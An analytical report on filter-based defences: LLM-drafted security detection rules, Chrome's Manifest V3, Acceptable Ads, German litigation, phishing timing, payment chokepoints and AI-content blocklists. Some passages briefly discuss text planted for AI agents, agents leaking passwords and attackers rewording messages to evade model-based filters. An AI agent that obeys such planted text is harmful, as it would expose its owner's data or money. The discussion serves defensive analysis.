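Language models can now draft detection rules from an example and a description of the rule language. The most detailed tests come from computer security, where rules serve the same basic purpose as in ad blocking but detect malicious e-mail or network traffic.

Bertiger, Filar and colleagues tested ADÉ, a system made by their employer, Sublime Security, in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025). ADÉ receives one malicious e-mail, examines its sender, links and attachments, and searches for existing rules against similar attacks. It then drafts a rule, checks its syntax, runs it on the original message and past e-mail, and revises it. A human reviewer approves the final rule.

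The researchers removed one expert-written rule at a time from ADÉ's reference material, gave ADÉ a malicious message that the missing rule had caught, and asked for a replacement. ADÉ's rules were narrower than the experts', with fewer hits and fewer false positives. The two sets were about equally brittle, by a measure that penalises exact matches on domains or addresses and rewards more general signs of an attack.

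The test's design probably contributed to the narrowness. The researchers acknowledge that ADÉ worked from a single message, while the experts had drawn on many messages and on general experience. Their accuracy score also doesn't reward a rule for catching more messages. It averages two fractions, the share of flagged messages that are malicious and the share that are both malicious and missed by every other rule. A rule that flags ten messages, all malicious and otherwise missed, gets a perfect 1.0. A rule that flags 1,000, of which 900 are malicious and 500 are both malicious and otherwise missed, gets 0.7, though it stops far more attacks.

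*RULEAUTOPILOT* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses language models to write rules for Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic for signs of intrusion. The system takes a recording of malware's network activity and removes connections that resemble normal background activity. This filtering cut 88.8% of the background and kept 98% of the relevant connections. A language model then drafts rules from what remains.

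Each rule must pass three tests: Suricata must be able to load it, it must match the malware recording, and it must not trigger an alert on a replayed collection of harmless traffic. If a rule fails, the model gets the details and up to three attempts to repair it. Across 1,296 recordings, testing and repair cut the false positive rate by about 95%, from 0.128% to 0.006%. Agreement with expert rules also rose, from 0.443 to 0.539 on the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

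The drafts improved greatly on false alarms, but with an F1 of 0.539, they still differ substantially from the experts' rules. Some of these differences may be harmless, because two rules can detect the same malware through different connections. More seriously, Rehman and colleagues excluded malware whose developers study the rules and change their traffic in response. Advertisers such as PopAds routinely adapted in this way.

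A better model raised scores more than the testing procedure that the paper emphasizes. On a sample of 200 recordings, the system scored 0.524 with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, and 0.656 with Claude Opus 5. General-purpose coding agents scored 0.400 and 0.416 with gpt-oss-120b and 0.623 with Claude Opus 5. The procedure therefore made a large difference only with the weaker model. With Claude Opus 5, its main advantage was cost, since it used 40 times fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

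### Where the maintenance cost goes

These systems make rules easy to draft, but EasyList's editors would still have to inspect each site, so more drafts could add to their queue.

Automatic replay would save more time if it worked as well for web pages as it does for network traffic. A computer can count a Suricata rule's false alarms because any match on harmless traffic is an error. But when an ad-blocking rule matches a request, someone still has to decide whether the page needed that request, and breakage detectors such as SINBAD can do only part of this work.

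People also still review the output of the newer systems. ADÉ's rules go to a reviewer. *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) uses a language model to decide which sites to block during student exams, and the model gives a reason with each verdict so that a human inspector can evaluate it. The written reason may speed up the inspection, but the model can also give a plausible reason for a wrong verdict.

Editors would have to inspect more rules if the rules were narrow. If each generated rule caught half as much as an expert's, editors would need twice as many rules for the same coverage, and would later have twice as many dead rules to find and remove. The minutes and tokens that researchers report for generating rules don't include that work.

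## Who sets the terms: browsers, courts or users?

A new rule is useful only if the browser lets an ad blocker apply it. Google sells more web advertising than anyone else and makes Chrome, which has about 65% of the browser market. It has shut uBlock Origin out of Chrome by changing the functions that extensions can use, without banning ad blocking or altering any filter list. Publishers have asked German courts to stop Adblock Plus. Its maker, eyeo, charges large companies to let some of their ads through.

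### How Chrome limits a blocker

Every browser extension contains a file called a manifest that lists the permissions it needs. Chrome's older manifest format, Manifest V2, gave ad blockers an interface called webRequest, through which Chrome passed each request to the blocker's own code. That code could cancel, redirect or allow the request based on any test a program can carry out.

Manifest V3 replaces this with declarativeNetRequest, an interface that accepts only rules in a fixed format and leaves the matching to Chrome. A blocker can't test a request in any way that the format can't express.

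Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) gives Chrome's limits as 330,000 rules packaged with an extension and 30,000 that it can add later. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, gives 30,000 as the maximum per extension and 330,000 as the total across all extensions in a browser. The difference matters because EasyList alone, with about 40,000 network and exception rules in 2019, would exceed a limit of 30,000 per extension.

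Google says V3 makes extensions safer and faster. Tech Times cites "Save Image As Type", an extension with hundreds of thousands of users that a group hijacked to steal the commissions shops pay for referring customers. But the article overstates V3's protection when it says a hijacked V3 extension can't inject code into pages. Extensions can still ask for permission to read and change pages, and ad blockers need that permission to hide ads.

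The change took years, as Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows. Chrome's store stopped accepting new public V2 extensions in January 2022. In October 2024, Google began disabling V2 extensions that people had already installed, and from July 2025 users could no longer turn them back on. Companies lost their exemption with the next version, Chrome 139.

A hidden setting still let users run V2 extensions. According to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*, Google planned to remove that setting in Chrome 150, due on 30 June 2026, and the remaining V2 settings about four weeks later. By late August, *Chrome's new rules ruined ad blockers* (Grush, 2026) described running a V2 extension in Chrome as virtually impossible.

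People can still switch browsers. Firefox continues to support V2, and Brave's built-in blocker doesn't depend on it. Edge and Opera, which use Chrome's underlying code, have signalled that they will follow Google, according to Manual do Usuário.

### Did V3 make blocking worse?

The Frankfurt researchers compared the V2 and V3 versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin (called uBlock Origin Lite in V3). In late 2024, they had ten copies of Chrome load each of 114 popular websites at the same time. One copy had no blocker, eight each had a single version of one blocker, and the last had all four V3 blockers. Each copy accepted cookies, reloaded the page and scrolled through it. A separate extension counted the ad slots, and the researchers identified trackers by checking the domains of outgoing requests against a database. They ran the experiment ten times and averaged the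 results.

On average, the V3 blockers removed 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per site than the V2 blockers. Neither difference was statistically significant, and two further samples, of 191 and 185 sites, gave similar results. The researchers, who had no ties to Google or to any blocker's maker, also compared 100 pairs of screenshots. In 14 pairs, only the V3 blocker left an empty box where an ad had been, and in two pairs only the V2 blocker did.

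The experiment found no significant difference between the versions, but it could have missed a real loss in blocking. The paper's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.8 ads per site in either direction, while the blockers typically removed a little over two. Comparing the versions site by site could have narrowed that margin, but the researchers used a test meant for unrelated groups. Even so, the measured gap was almost zero, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that V3 ruined ordinary ad blocking.

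The critics' better argument is about features the experiment didn't test. Grush points out that uBlock Origin Lite lacks custom filter lists and dynamic filtering, though he thinks it may be good enough for casual use. The experiment used default settings, so it couldn't measure the loss of features that people have to set up themselves. It also didn't examine video ads, and the researchers dropped sites that acted against ad blockers, where a blocker is most likely to need new methods.

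Today's blocking rate also doesn't measure how quickly a blocker can respond to new evasions. Under V2, a blocker could download a new list and use all of it immediately. Under V3, the rules packaged with an extension normally change only when its developer publishes an update through Chrome's store, so any delay in approving that update leaves users exposed for longer. Blockers can avoid some of this delay because V3 lets them add a limited number of rules directly, and Adblock Plus now sends its users only the differences between successive versions of a list.

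An evasion that no existing type of rule can block is more serious. When advertisers began delivering ads through WebRTC, Adblock Plus needed new code as well as new rules. If a future evasion requires a kind of request matching that V3 doesn't offer, a blocker's developers can no longer add it themselves. They will have to work around the restriction or persuade Google to change it. Google has made some changes at developers' request, including raising the limit on the number of rules.

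To measure the effect, researchers would have to time how quickly each version stopped the same new evasion, which *Privacy vs. Profit* did not do. Its results are good evidence about ordinary display ads in late 2024 but very weak evidence about the next campaign like YouTube's.

### Who pays for Acceptable Ads?

eyeo introduced Acceptable Ads, the exception list that Adblock Plus switches on by default, in 2011. A body called the Acceptable Ads Committee maintains the standard that the ads must meet. Companies pay eyeo a licence fee if the programme brings them more than 10 million extra ad views a month, and smaller ones take part free. More than 48,000 publishers participate, according to Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025), in *Sheep’s clothing, wolfish impact*.

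Supporters can argue that this benefits both sides, because publishers earn money from people who would otherwise see no ads, and those people get less intrusive advertising. It may also work better for publishers than turning people away. *Agentic AI* describes field experiments at Forbes in which blocking access for people with ad blockers reduced engagement, especially among less loyal readers. A softer approach with less intrusive ads kept a broader audience and gradually persuaded some readers to allow ads on the site.

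Critics see eyeo's fee as a toll because eyeo blocks a company's ads and then charges to let them through. The fee is worth paying only if enough users keep the default setting that allows these ads. *MyAdChoices* (2016) argued that the approach gave users no real control, because the blocker's developers decided which ads were acceptable. uBlock Origin has no such programme.

Two independent studies found problems with the ads that get through. NC State's *Study Finds Flaws in Tools Used to Enforce Online Ad Standards* describes how Ahsan Zafar and Anupam Das checked 10,000 popular sites on the programme's exception list. They found that 991 had at least one ad that broke the standard, most often because it was too large or covered part of the page. Many exception rules were too broad, and some did not check an ad's size. With tighter rules, 32% of those sites would have complied, but they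 also blocked slightly more of the ads that met the standard.

Roongta and colleagues collected ads in the United States and Germany, using browser profiles set up as adults or minors, and had a language model flag deceptive, unsuitable or annoying ones. Adblock Plus users saw 13.6% more problematic ads than people with no blocker, and the increase for minors was 21.8%. The study covered just over 1,200 ads, so the figures for smaller groups are less certain.

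The standard mainly covers an ad's appearance and position, so this finding doesn't show that companies broke it. A small, clearly labelled ad for a fake cure could comply. But people who leave the default on probably expect "acceptable" to apply to an ad's content too. The researchers suggest that the programme may attract worse advertisers, because reputable ad networks have less reason to accept the cost of joining.

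On this evidence, Acceptable Ads is both a compromise and a charge for letting ads through. Users can opt out at any time, but eyeo earns its fees from people who never change the default setting.

In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google co-founded with trade associations and publishers, published a list of ad formats it considered unacceptable. Chrome's built-in ad filter later began enforcing those standards. Google thus helped write the standards and enforced them, while selling much of the advertising they covered. According to *Agentic AI*, neither the filter-list volunteers nor consumer groups had formal representation in the coalition.

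### What the German courts have decided

The longest legal fight over ad blocking is between eyeo and the German publisher Axel Springer, which sued in 2014. Springer first relied on unfair competition law. A Cologne appeal court accepted part of its case and held that charging companies to let their ads through unduly influenced them. In April 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned that ruling. The IPKat's *German FCJ declares AdBlock Plus legal* (2018) explains that the court considered any interference with Springer's business indirect, because users decide whether to install the blocker.

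In October 2019, in a second case brought by other media companies, the court again found no unfair competition but said that the lower court had dismissed the antitrust claim against eyeo too quickly. *Ad blocker could contravene German cartel law* (Henrich, 2020) reports that eyeo could hold a dominant position if a website had no other commercially viable way to reach people who used Adblock Plus. The relevant market was access to those people, so a blocker could dominate it without dominating advertising as a whole. The court sent the claim back to the Munich court, which would have to weigh both sides' interests before deciding whether eyeo had broken the law.

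Springer then argued under copyright law that its web pages contain computer programs and that Adblock Plus makes unauthorised changes to them. Its complaint is also linked to false positives, because a faulty filter-list entry hid some of its editorial content in 2016. Two Hamburg courts rejected the copyright argument. The appeal court reasoned that the blocker doesn't change the publisher's file, only the temporary structures that a browser builds from it to display the page.

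On 31 July 2025, the Federal Court of Justice sent part of this case back to the appeal court in Hamburg. The IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) sets out the Federal Court's objections. The appeal court had not identified which code it was treating as protected, and it had said both that the blocker left the program's substance alone and that it overwrote some of the program's commands. It had also ignored Springer's argument about bytecode, an intermediate form of a program that the browser's engine runs. The bytecode might be protected too, and the blocker might alter it.

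eyeo's response, *German court decision*, blames "technicalities" for prolonging the dispute. That undersells the ruling, because the open question is whether an ad blocker changes a protected program, and Springer's whole copyright claim depends on the answer. But the court didn't hold that ad blocking infringes copyright. Even if Hamburg finds that Adblock Plus alters protected code, eyeo could still argue that a publisher who puts a page online for free consents to such changes, or that a legal exception for temporary copies applies. The case was still pending in August 2026.

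A ruling for Springer could affect extensions that enlarge text or translate a page as well as ad blockers, because they all change what the browser builds from the publisher's file.

### YouTube's campaign

YouTube has relied on its terms of service and its control of the video player instead of the courts. It stepped up its measures against ad blockers in 2023, and they continue. The Swedish site Adblock (2026) reported in November that YouTube warns on its help page that blocking ads breaks its terms and that it may stop viewers' videos. Viewers can allow ads, pay for a subscription, or keep the blocker and risk losing playback.

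The pressure has not ended blocking on YouTube. In July 2026, DuckDuckGo's browser began blocking ads before and during YouTube videos by default on iPhones, Windows and Macs, using uBlock Origin's filter lists, according to Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026). A browser maker can also strengthen filter lists by giving them to people who would never install an extension.

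YouTube gains whenever someone gives up on blocking and watches the ads or pays, so it doesn't have to defeat every blocker. TechRadar's *YouTube Premium celebrates a record 150 million subscribers* gives the size of the paying audience in October 2026, but many of those people may have subscribed for other reasons. Paying doesn't always remove the ads, either. Siddiqui (2026), in *YouTube viewers report aggressive new ad surge*, collected posts from annoyed users who said they were seeing more ads, including subscribers to the cheaper Premium Lite plan. The posts don't measure how many ads people saw.

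### "A treaty, not a victory"

In an August 2026 TechRadar essay, *The AI industry is about to relearn every lesson*, Cornelius Witt drew lessons from this history for AI companies starting to sell advertising. He wrote that the ad-blocking wars ended in "a treaty, not a victory", meaning a rough settlement in which advertisers use formats that many users tolerate, disclose what is paid for, and leave users meaningful control. Witt leads communications for Adblock Plus and AdBlock at eyeo, which makes its money from such an arrangement.

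He is right that neither side won. Advertising still pays for much of the web, and many people still block it. But his figure of over a billion matches eyeo's own broad estimate and probably includes Adblock Plus users who see Acceptable Ads, so it isn't a count of people who have rejected advertising.

Witt's account of the courts is accurate but incomplete. He writes that almost all legal challenges to ad blockers failed and that one German case is still pending, but he omits the 2019 antitrust ruling. That ruling is awkward for his argument because it concerned the fees central to the settlement he recommends.

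He also writes that every technical escalation met a counter-escalation. That fits the record of advertisers changing addresses and list editors responding, but it fits Manifest V3 less well. Developers built V3 blockers that seem to work on ordinary pages, but they could not restore the old interface in Chrome, so users had to accept the new limits or change browsers. His essay doesn't mention V3, though the essay was published six days before Google removed the last V2 extensions from its store.

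"Treaty" also overstates the agreement behind Acceptable Ads, because several of the main parties never accepted it. uBlock Origin rejected it, Springer is still in court, and YouTube stops videos for people who block its ads. Zafar and Das found that non-compliant ads got past the standard's own enforcement on about a tenth of the sites they checked. Acceptable Ads is better described as a contract between eyeo and participating companies. Users accept it by default but can refuse it.

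Witt's advice may still be sound, because an AI company that labels and limits its ads probably gives people less reason to install a blocker. But he says the choice of approach "sits with the AI companies themselves", which leaves users dependent on the companies' restraint.

*Agentic AI* reads the same history differently, arguing that users keep control only if they have independent software to turn to, as they do with Firefox, or a formal way to challenge the companies' decisions. It raises concerns about the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI systems to outside tools and data. Anthropic released the protocol in 2024 and later gave it to a foundation whose governing board consists of companies that provide AI platforms. User groups have no formal standing there. The paper compares only four older technologies, so it can't show that this arrangement will end badly. But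 Chrome's history shows that whoever controls an interface can decide what a filter can do, even when the filter's rules are public and anyone can edit a copy.

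## What made web ads filterable, and does AI-generated manipulation share it?

EasyList's volunteers could remove most ads by matching the server that a request went to or the box on the page that held the ad, without having to judge whether the ad was honest or persuasive. This worked partly because of how companies sell and deliver web advertising, but AI-generated manipulation often reaches people in other ways.

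### The conditions that helped ad blocking

Thousands of websites get their ads from the same companies, so a rule an editor writes after a complaint about one newspaper also works on sites the editor has never visited. Server-side tracking weakens this advantage.

Changing an address also costs an advertiser something. The cost is low, but most advertisers apparently didn't pay it when a rule blocked them.

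Small expenses and obstacles seem to matter in phishing too, where criminals imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined about 28,000 domains that phishers had registered and compared their numbers with 73 features of domain sellers and of domain endings such as .com or .top. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, and strict limits on who could register were associated with 63% fewer. Sellers that let a program register domains or open accounts had about five times as many malicious registrations as those that didn't.

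These are correlations, and criminals can move to another seller. The paper cites an earlier case in which spammers switched to other domain endings after China's registry tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10.

Advertisers also need people to notice their ads, and the law often requires a label. People who notice an ad can report it, and reports accumulate where many people see the same thing. The data that Alrizah and colleagues collected include 201 reports of missed ads on YouTube, 98 on Yahoo and 73 on Facebook. EasyList needed such reports because it had no automatic way to follow an ad after a site renamed the ad's container.

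Finally, the person who installs an ad blocker controls the computer it runs on, within the limits that the browser's maker sets.

The three kinds of AI-generated manipulation meet these conditions to different degrees. The entries below are judgements about how each kind works, not measurements.

| Condition | AI-written bulk spam | Persuasion in a chatbot's answer | Text aimed at AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
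| Many items share a few sources | Partly: the wording varies, but messages may share accounts, links and payment | Yes, but the same source also supplies the honest answers | Often not: an attacker can plant text on many ordinary sites |
| Changing what the rule matches costs something | Not for wording; somewhat for domains and accounts | No: the model writes each answer afresh | Not for wording; more for the place where stolen data or money goes |
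| People must notice it, and it often has a label | They must notice it, but it has no label | It can work unnoticed; a label depends on the company and the law | Only the agent has to read it |
| People can see and report a miss | Usually | Rarely: they can't see the answer they would otherwise have got | Rarely: the agent's owner may never see the page |
| The user controls the filter | Partly: the mail provider usually runs it | Barely: the company runs the model and the interface | Only if the user, and not a company, runs the agent |

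Persuasion inside chatbot answers looks hardest to filter. A few companies run the most popular chatbots, and similar concentration helped EasyList block web ads, but a rule that blocks a chatbot company's server also blocks the chatbot. An agent's owner has one advantage over a web user, because the agent can keep a complete log of what it read and the owner can search it after something goes wrong.

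### How long can a new variant escape?

This report's own simple model illustrates why the speed of change matters. Suppose an advertiser runs a new variant of an ad for L days, with the same number of views each day, and users' devices start blocking it D days after it appears. The share of views that escape blocking is then the smaller of 1 and D/L.

EasyList's editors took an average of 6.05 days to fix a reported miss. Adblock Plus had moved to daily updates of the list by 2019, so a device waits another half a day on average, which brings the total delay, D, to 6.55 days. A variant that lasts 30 days therefore escapes blocking for 22% of its life, and one that lasts seven days escapes for 94%. An advertiser who replaces an ad every week instead of every month avoids most of the blocking, even though the editors work just as fast.

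This value of D leaves out the unmeasured time before anyone reports the ad. If that time were three days, the 30-day variant would escape the filter for 32% of its life and the seven-day variant for all of it.

Using an average repair time has the opposite effect, because most repairs were quick and a few took weeks. If nine fixes in ten reach users after 1.5 days and the tenth takes 50.5 days, the average is 6.4 days. Based on that figure, a variant that lasts seven days would appear to escape the filter for 91% of its life. But nine in ten variants would actually escape for 21% of their lives and the tenth for all of it, an average of 29%. The 94% could therefore be far too high for a typical weekly variant if people report it promptly.

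### What phishing shows about the model

Phishing is one test of this model, because browsers use lists to block phishing pages and researchers have timed the attacks. For *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitated. Many fake pages loaded images from the company's real site or sent victims there afterwards, so the researchers could tell from the company's records when people had visited the fake pages.

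The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last, and security services detected it almost nine hours after the first victim arrived. Visits were heaviest early in the attack, so 63% of victims came before detection, compared with about 41% if traffic had been constant. Assuming constant traffic therefore understates the harm from a slow response.

Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect, though they cut the attacks' success rate by more than half within the first two. These figures are averages, and attacks varied widely. The largest 10% accounted for 89% of victims, and some sites stayed online for up to nine months. Phishing sites commonly show harmless content to the programs that check them, so even a long-lived site may be hard to block.

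Other studies timed different intervals. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) followed 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined 5,854 domains from scam texts that people in Britain had reported. A Google blog post (2024) described the unsafe sites that Chrome blocks.

| Source | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
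| Google | Life of an unsafe site | Under 10 minutes for most |
| Oest and colleagues | First victim to detection | About 9 hours on average |
| Oest and colleagues | First victim to last victim | 21 hours on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Registration of a malicious domain to detection | Median of 16.3 days |
| Lim and colleagues | Detection to the domain's removal | 11.5 days on average |
| *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* | Life of a text-scam domain | Median of 118 days |

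These results can all be right, because a criminal may register a domain weeks before using it, put several short-lived pages on it, and leave it registered after the last victim has gone. For the exposure model, the time since the first victim matters more than the time since registration. But the text-scam domains suggest that not every variant disappears quickly. If people kept visiting one of these domains for all 118 days, a filter as slow as EasyList would miss less than 6% of the visits.

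Google's sites are at the other extreme. Chrome used to keep a blocklist on each device and update it every 30 to 60 minutes. Even if Google had detected every site instantly, the update would have taken 15 to 30 minutes on average to reach a device, longer than most of the sites existed. Chrome therefore began checking addresses with a server at each visit. This shortens D, but it makes users depend on a company's server.

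### When every message is different

A language model can write a new message for each recipient, so a particular wording may reach only one person. A rule against that wording then protects nobody, however quickly an editor writes it. But L is how long whatever the rule matches stays in use, and a rule can match something other than the text. If 10,000 differently worded e-mails link to one domain for a month, a rule against that domain can be useful for up to a month.

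Filters therefore need to match something the sender reuses, such as an account, a domain, a link or a way of receiving money. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and writes rules for the whole campaign. In tests, its rules covered a median of 100% of a campaign's known addresses, and it identified campaigns a median of eight days before experts verified them.

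It also found 77,391 addresses that were missing from the researchers' original data. At least one of 90 security engines later flagged 80.5% of them, but this test is lenient because a single engine can be wrong. The researchers found no false positives among top-ranking websites, but EasyList's longest-lasting errors were mostly on small sites.

### Following the payments

The best evidence for filtering on what senders reuse comes from e-mail spam. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They followed the links to shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software, then made purchases to find out which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised. This figure assumes that all the shops in a sales programme used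 the same bank, which the test purchases largely confirmed.

The sellers could easily replace everything except the merchant accounts they needed to take card payments. Domains cost less than $1 each in bulk, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But opening a new merchant account required days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no provider that would do it in less than five days. They kept buying for another four months, and in that time many programmes changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

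The researchers proposed a "financial blacklist" of banks. American card-issuing banks would refuse certain payments to the banks on the list, and a few test purchases would show when to add another bank. The researchers expected the issuing banks to update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts, which would reverse the advantage PopAds had over EasyList.

Brand owners and card companies soon tried something similar by closing individual merchant accounts. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and found that card sales of counterfeit software collapsed where the effort was focused. Online pharmacies faced less careful action and suffered less, though some programmes closed and others lost orders. The paper estimated that a seller could replace a domain within minutes for a few dollars, while losing a bank could mean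 weeks of work and the loss of hundreds of thousands of dollars in revenue that the bank had held back.

Closing one merchant account can also affect many sites. IACC's *RogueBlock*, an anti-counterfeiting trade group's page about its own programme, reports that the programme closed more than 5,000 merchant accounts and affected more than 200,000 websites, or about 40 per account. The group has an interest in reporting a high figure, and "affected" doesn't mean that the sites shut down.

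Sellers found ways around these measures too. USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a summary of a conference talk, describes middlemen who sell card processing designed to survive complaints. Other criminals avoid cards. *Beyond the Prank* (2026), based on interviews with people who pose as victims of fake technical-support calls, reports that scammers are moving to cryptocurrency and quickly replacing phone numbers, domains and other tools.

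Cryptocurrency doesn't always remove the bottleneck. *Give and Take* (2024) found that at least 58% of victims of cryptocurrency giveaway scams paid through centralised exchanges, companies that hold and trade the currency for customers. If an exchange learns the scammer's address in time, it can warn the customer or stop the payment, much as a bank can.

A more recent method uses this bottleneck to find fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) argues that fraudsters can easily create fake customer accounts but struggle to create many merchants to receive the money, because each merchant needs an identity check. Many fake customers therefore pay a few merchants.

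The method starts with a weak sign of fraud, such as a phone with its security restrictions removed. Suppose 5% of ordinary customers have such a phone. A merchant with 1,000 customers should then have about 50 who do, and the number would rarely exceed 70 by chance. If 990 have one, chance is not a plausible explanation. In one incident, a weak sign used alone had a precision of 16%. Combining it with the concentration of payments raised precision above 91%, with recall above 99%.

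The researchers He and Loh say that a company could publish this method safely, because evading it would require many more merchant accounts. Filter lists would benefit from rules this hard to evade. But He and Loh work for Grab, the ride-hailing and delivery company, and tested the method on only two past incidents. They expect it to work less well where criminals can use loosely regulated cryptocurrency services or resell digital goods automatically.

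Some manipulation involves no payment that a filter could trace. A chatbot's answer can change someone's opinion without a request for money, and an agent can leak a password that an attacker uses elsewhere.

### Five predictions

The evidence on ads, spam and phishing supports these predictions about filters for AI-generated manipulation:

1. Filters that recognise wording will need frequent retraining as language models change, while rules that match domains, accounts or payments will last longer. A text detector that kept its recall for a year on newly released models, without retraining, would refute this.
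2. A few operators will do most of the evading, and they will mostly use cheap methods such as rewording text or changing accounts. Evidence that most senders evade filters, or that elaborate attacks on detectors are common outside laboratories, would count against this.
3. Detectors that look only at text will flag too much honest material for services to delete what they flag automatically, especially where manipulation is rare. A detector with high recall and high precision on ordinary traffic would refute this. A test set that is half manipulation would not be enough.
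4. Independent filters will be able to remove chatbot ads that a company delivers in separate, labelled boxes, but they won't reliably remove paid persuasion from the sentences of an answer. This prediction would fail if an outside filter could do so without the company's cooperation.
5. Restricting what an AI agent can do will prevent more harm than trying to recognise malicious text. A text filter that prevented as much harm, even after attackers had studied it, would refute this.

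### Is the comparison sound?

The best argument against the comparison is that ad blockers recognize ads by their web addresses and page elements, while manipulation depends on what a message means. An address or page element doesn't show whether a chatbot recommended a hotel because it was good or because the hotel had paid. If this is right, EasyList's history is a poor guide, and it would be better to study language models that can read a message and judge it.

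This is largely right about persuasion inside chatbot answers. The history of ad blocking is still useful there, mainly as a warning, because filter lists also worked poorly when a site put a tracking script in the same file as code the page needed.

The objection is weaker for spam and for attacks on agents, because these usually have to cause a click, a payment, a transfer of data or something else outside the text. A filter can match the destination of any of these without understanding the message. A language model that reads for meaning could add protection, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until a similar model accepts it, much as Tramèr and colleagues altered images until visual detectors missed them. The attacker would still need somewhere to receive the money or data, and the spam sellers' experience suggests that this can be much harder to replace than wording or a domain.

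## Do blocklists and detectors keep AI-generated spam out?

Volunteers now maintain lists that ad-blocking software uses to block AI-generated websites, and companies sell detectors that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. The lists are small, and their editors often can't confirm that a listed site belongs there. The best detectors make few mistakes on undisguised text, but easy rewriting gets a lot of AI text past some of them. Mail providers and the music service Deezer can do more because they also know who sent something and what happened to it afterwards.

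### Blocklists for AI-generated sites

laylavish's *uBlockOrigin & uBlacklist Huge AI Blocklist* covers more than 1,000 hand-picked sites that contain AI-generated material. Its purpose is to clean up image searches, so its main version works on the results pages of search engines. A typical rule has this form:

`duckduckgo.com,bing.com##a[href*="example.com"]:upward(li):remove()`

On the two search engines named at the start, the rule finds any link whose address contains "example.com" and deletes the list item that holds it. People can still reach the site through links elsewhere. The rule would also delete results from notexample.com. In an ordinary network rule, the two vertical bars prevent this mistake.

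The AI blocklist seems to have grown slowly. It had about 1,000 addresses in October 2024, according to *AI Blocklist blocks AI-generated images from image search engines* (Brinkmann, 2024), and the project still described it as "1000+" in June 2025. The latest change at that point hid the "Try Gemini" buttons in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Docs rather than blocking AI-generated sites. By then, EasyList's editors were making more than 100 commits a day.

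A newer list by alvi-se covers content farms, sites that publish large numbers of cheaply produced articles to attract search traffic and sell advertising. Its rules block the sites themselves. According to SourcePulse's *ai-ublock-blacklist*, the curator finds these sites while browsing and looks for signs such as generic introductions, missing sources and too many referral links. The list leans towards Italian sites because of where the curator lives. In one 30-day period, about a year after the list began, people submitted six issues and one pull request.

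EasyList gets reports from a huge number of users, while the AI blocklists have far fewer. AI Content Shield, a browser add-on that reuses open blocklists, had 2,356 Firefox users in May 2026, compared with nearly 11 million for uBlock Origin in August. Many people probably load the AI lists directly into uBlock Origin, so the add-on's figure understates the lists' audience.

Nobody has a good total for AI-generated sites, so the share that the lists cover is hard to estimate. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted 1,271 AI-generated news sites by May 2025. The Huge AI Blocklist has about as many entries, but it concentrates on images, so it probably includes very few of those news sites. AI Content Shield tells customers, without citing a source, that 60% of internet content is AI-generated.

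Domains can also be sold. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, identified many sites linked to a company that buys news publications and turns them into AI-powered content mills. A site like this starts with a good reputation and years of human-written articles, so readers have little reason to report it at first. Blocking the domain later also hides the old articles. But with a list of one owner's sites, a blocklist editor can block them all without waiting for a complaint about each.

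### Disputes over what belongs on a list

An EasyList editor can confirm a reported ad by loading the page, but there is no equally simple way to confirm that writing is AI-generated. Many sites also mix human and machine work. The Huge AI Blocklist puts such sites, including DeviantArt, ArtStation and stock photo libraries, on a separate "nuclear" list that users can switch on.

Members of the Privacy Guides forum debated a new blocklist in *uBlock Origin filter list to block AI generated content and websites*. Someone had proposed adding an entire domain to it because an author there allegedly published AI-generated articles alongside human-written ones. Blocking articles individually would have required a new rule for every article the author published. One member worried that an AI agent might flood the list with requests to block human sites. Another preferred some false positives to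 wasting time on AI-generated pages. Some wanted search engines to do the filtering, but others replied that search engines could abuse that power too.

Keyword rules cause cruder mistakes. The Huge AI Blocklist's maintainers removed keyword rules from the main list because they match words regardless of context, and now offer them as optional extras. One rule hides any search result whose link text contains "Ai", which includes results with "Airbus" in the link. Another hides results containing "diffusion", including those about diffusion in physics.

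Readers also complained about very narrow rules. In a Hacker News discussion from late 2025, copied by frontpage, they noticed entries for a few social media accounts and for individual Amazon products, including a rabbit colouring book. A seller can get round a product entry by relisting the product. One reader had hoped for a list that removed spam sites from search results and thought this one looked more like a vendetta against AI in general.

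Lists work better on things that a company has already labelled or put in its own container. SourcePulse's *Stevos-AI-Blocklist* describes a list that mainly hides AI features on websites. Within five months, 799 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, more than the 581 who bookmarked alvi-se's list in about a year. Mandrysz (2026) sells *Weedout for YouTube*, a Safari extension that removes videos with YouTube's "Made with AI" label. Mandrysz promises "no false accusations", which is only true if YouTube's labels are right, and the extension leaves every unlabelled video alone. Storey's ad blocker had the same limitation when it relied on the AdChoices icon.

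### How a detector judges text

Detectors examine the writing itself, so they don't need a list. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are, which researchers call perplexity, and how much the surprise varies through the text. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is often more predictable and even than a person's.

Pangram and Originality.ai instead train a classifier on human and AI writing. Pangram's developers also look for human passages that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on them to lower its false positive rate.

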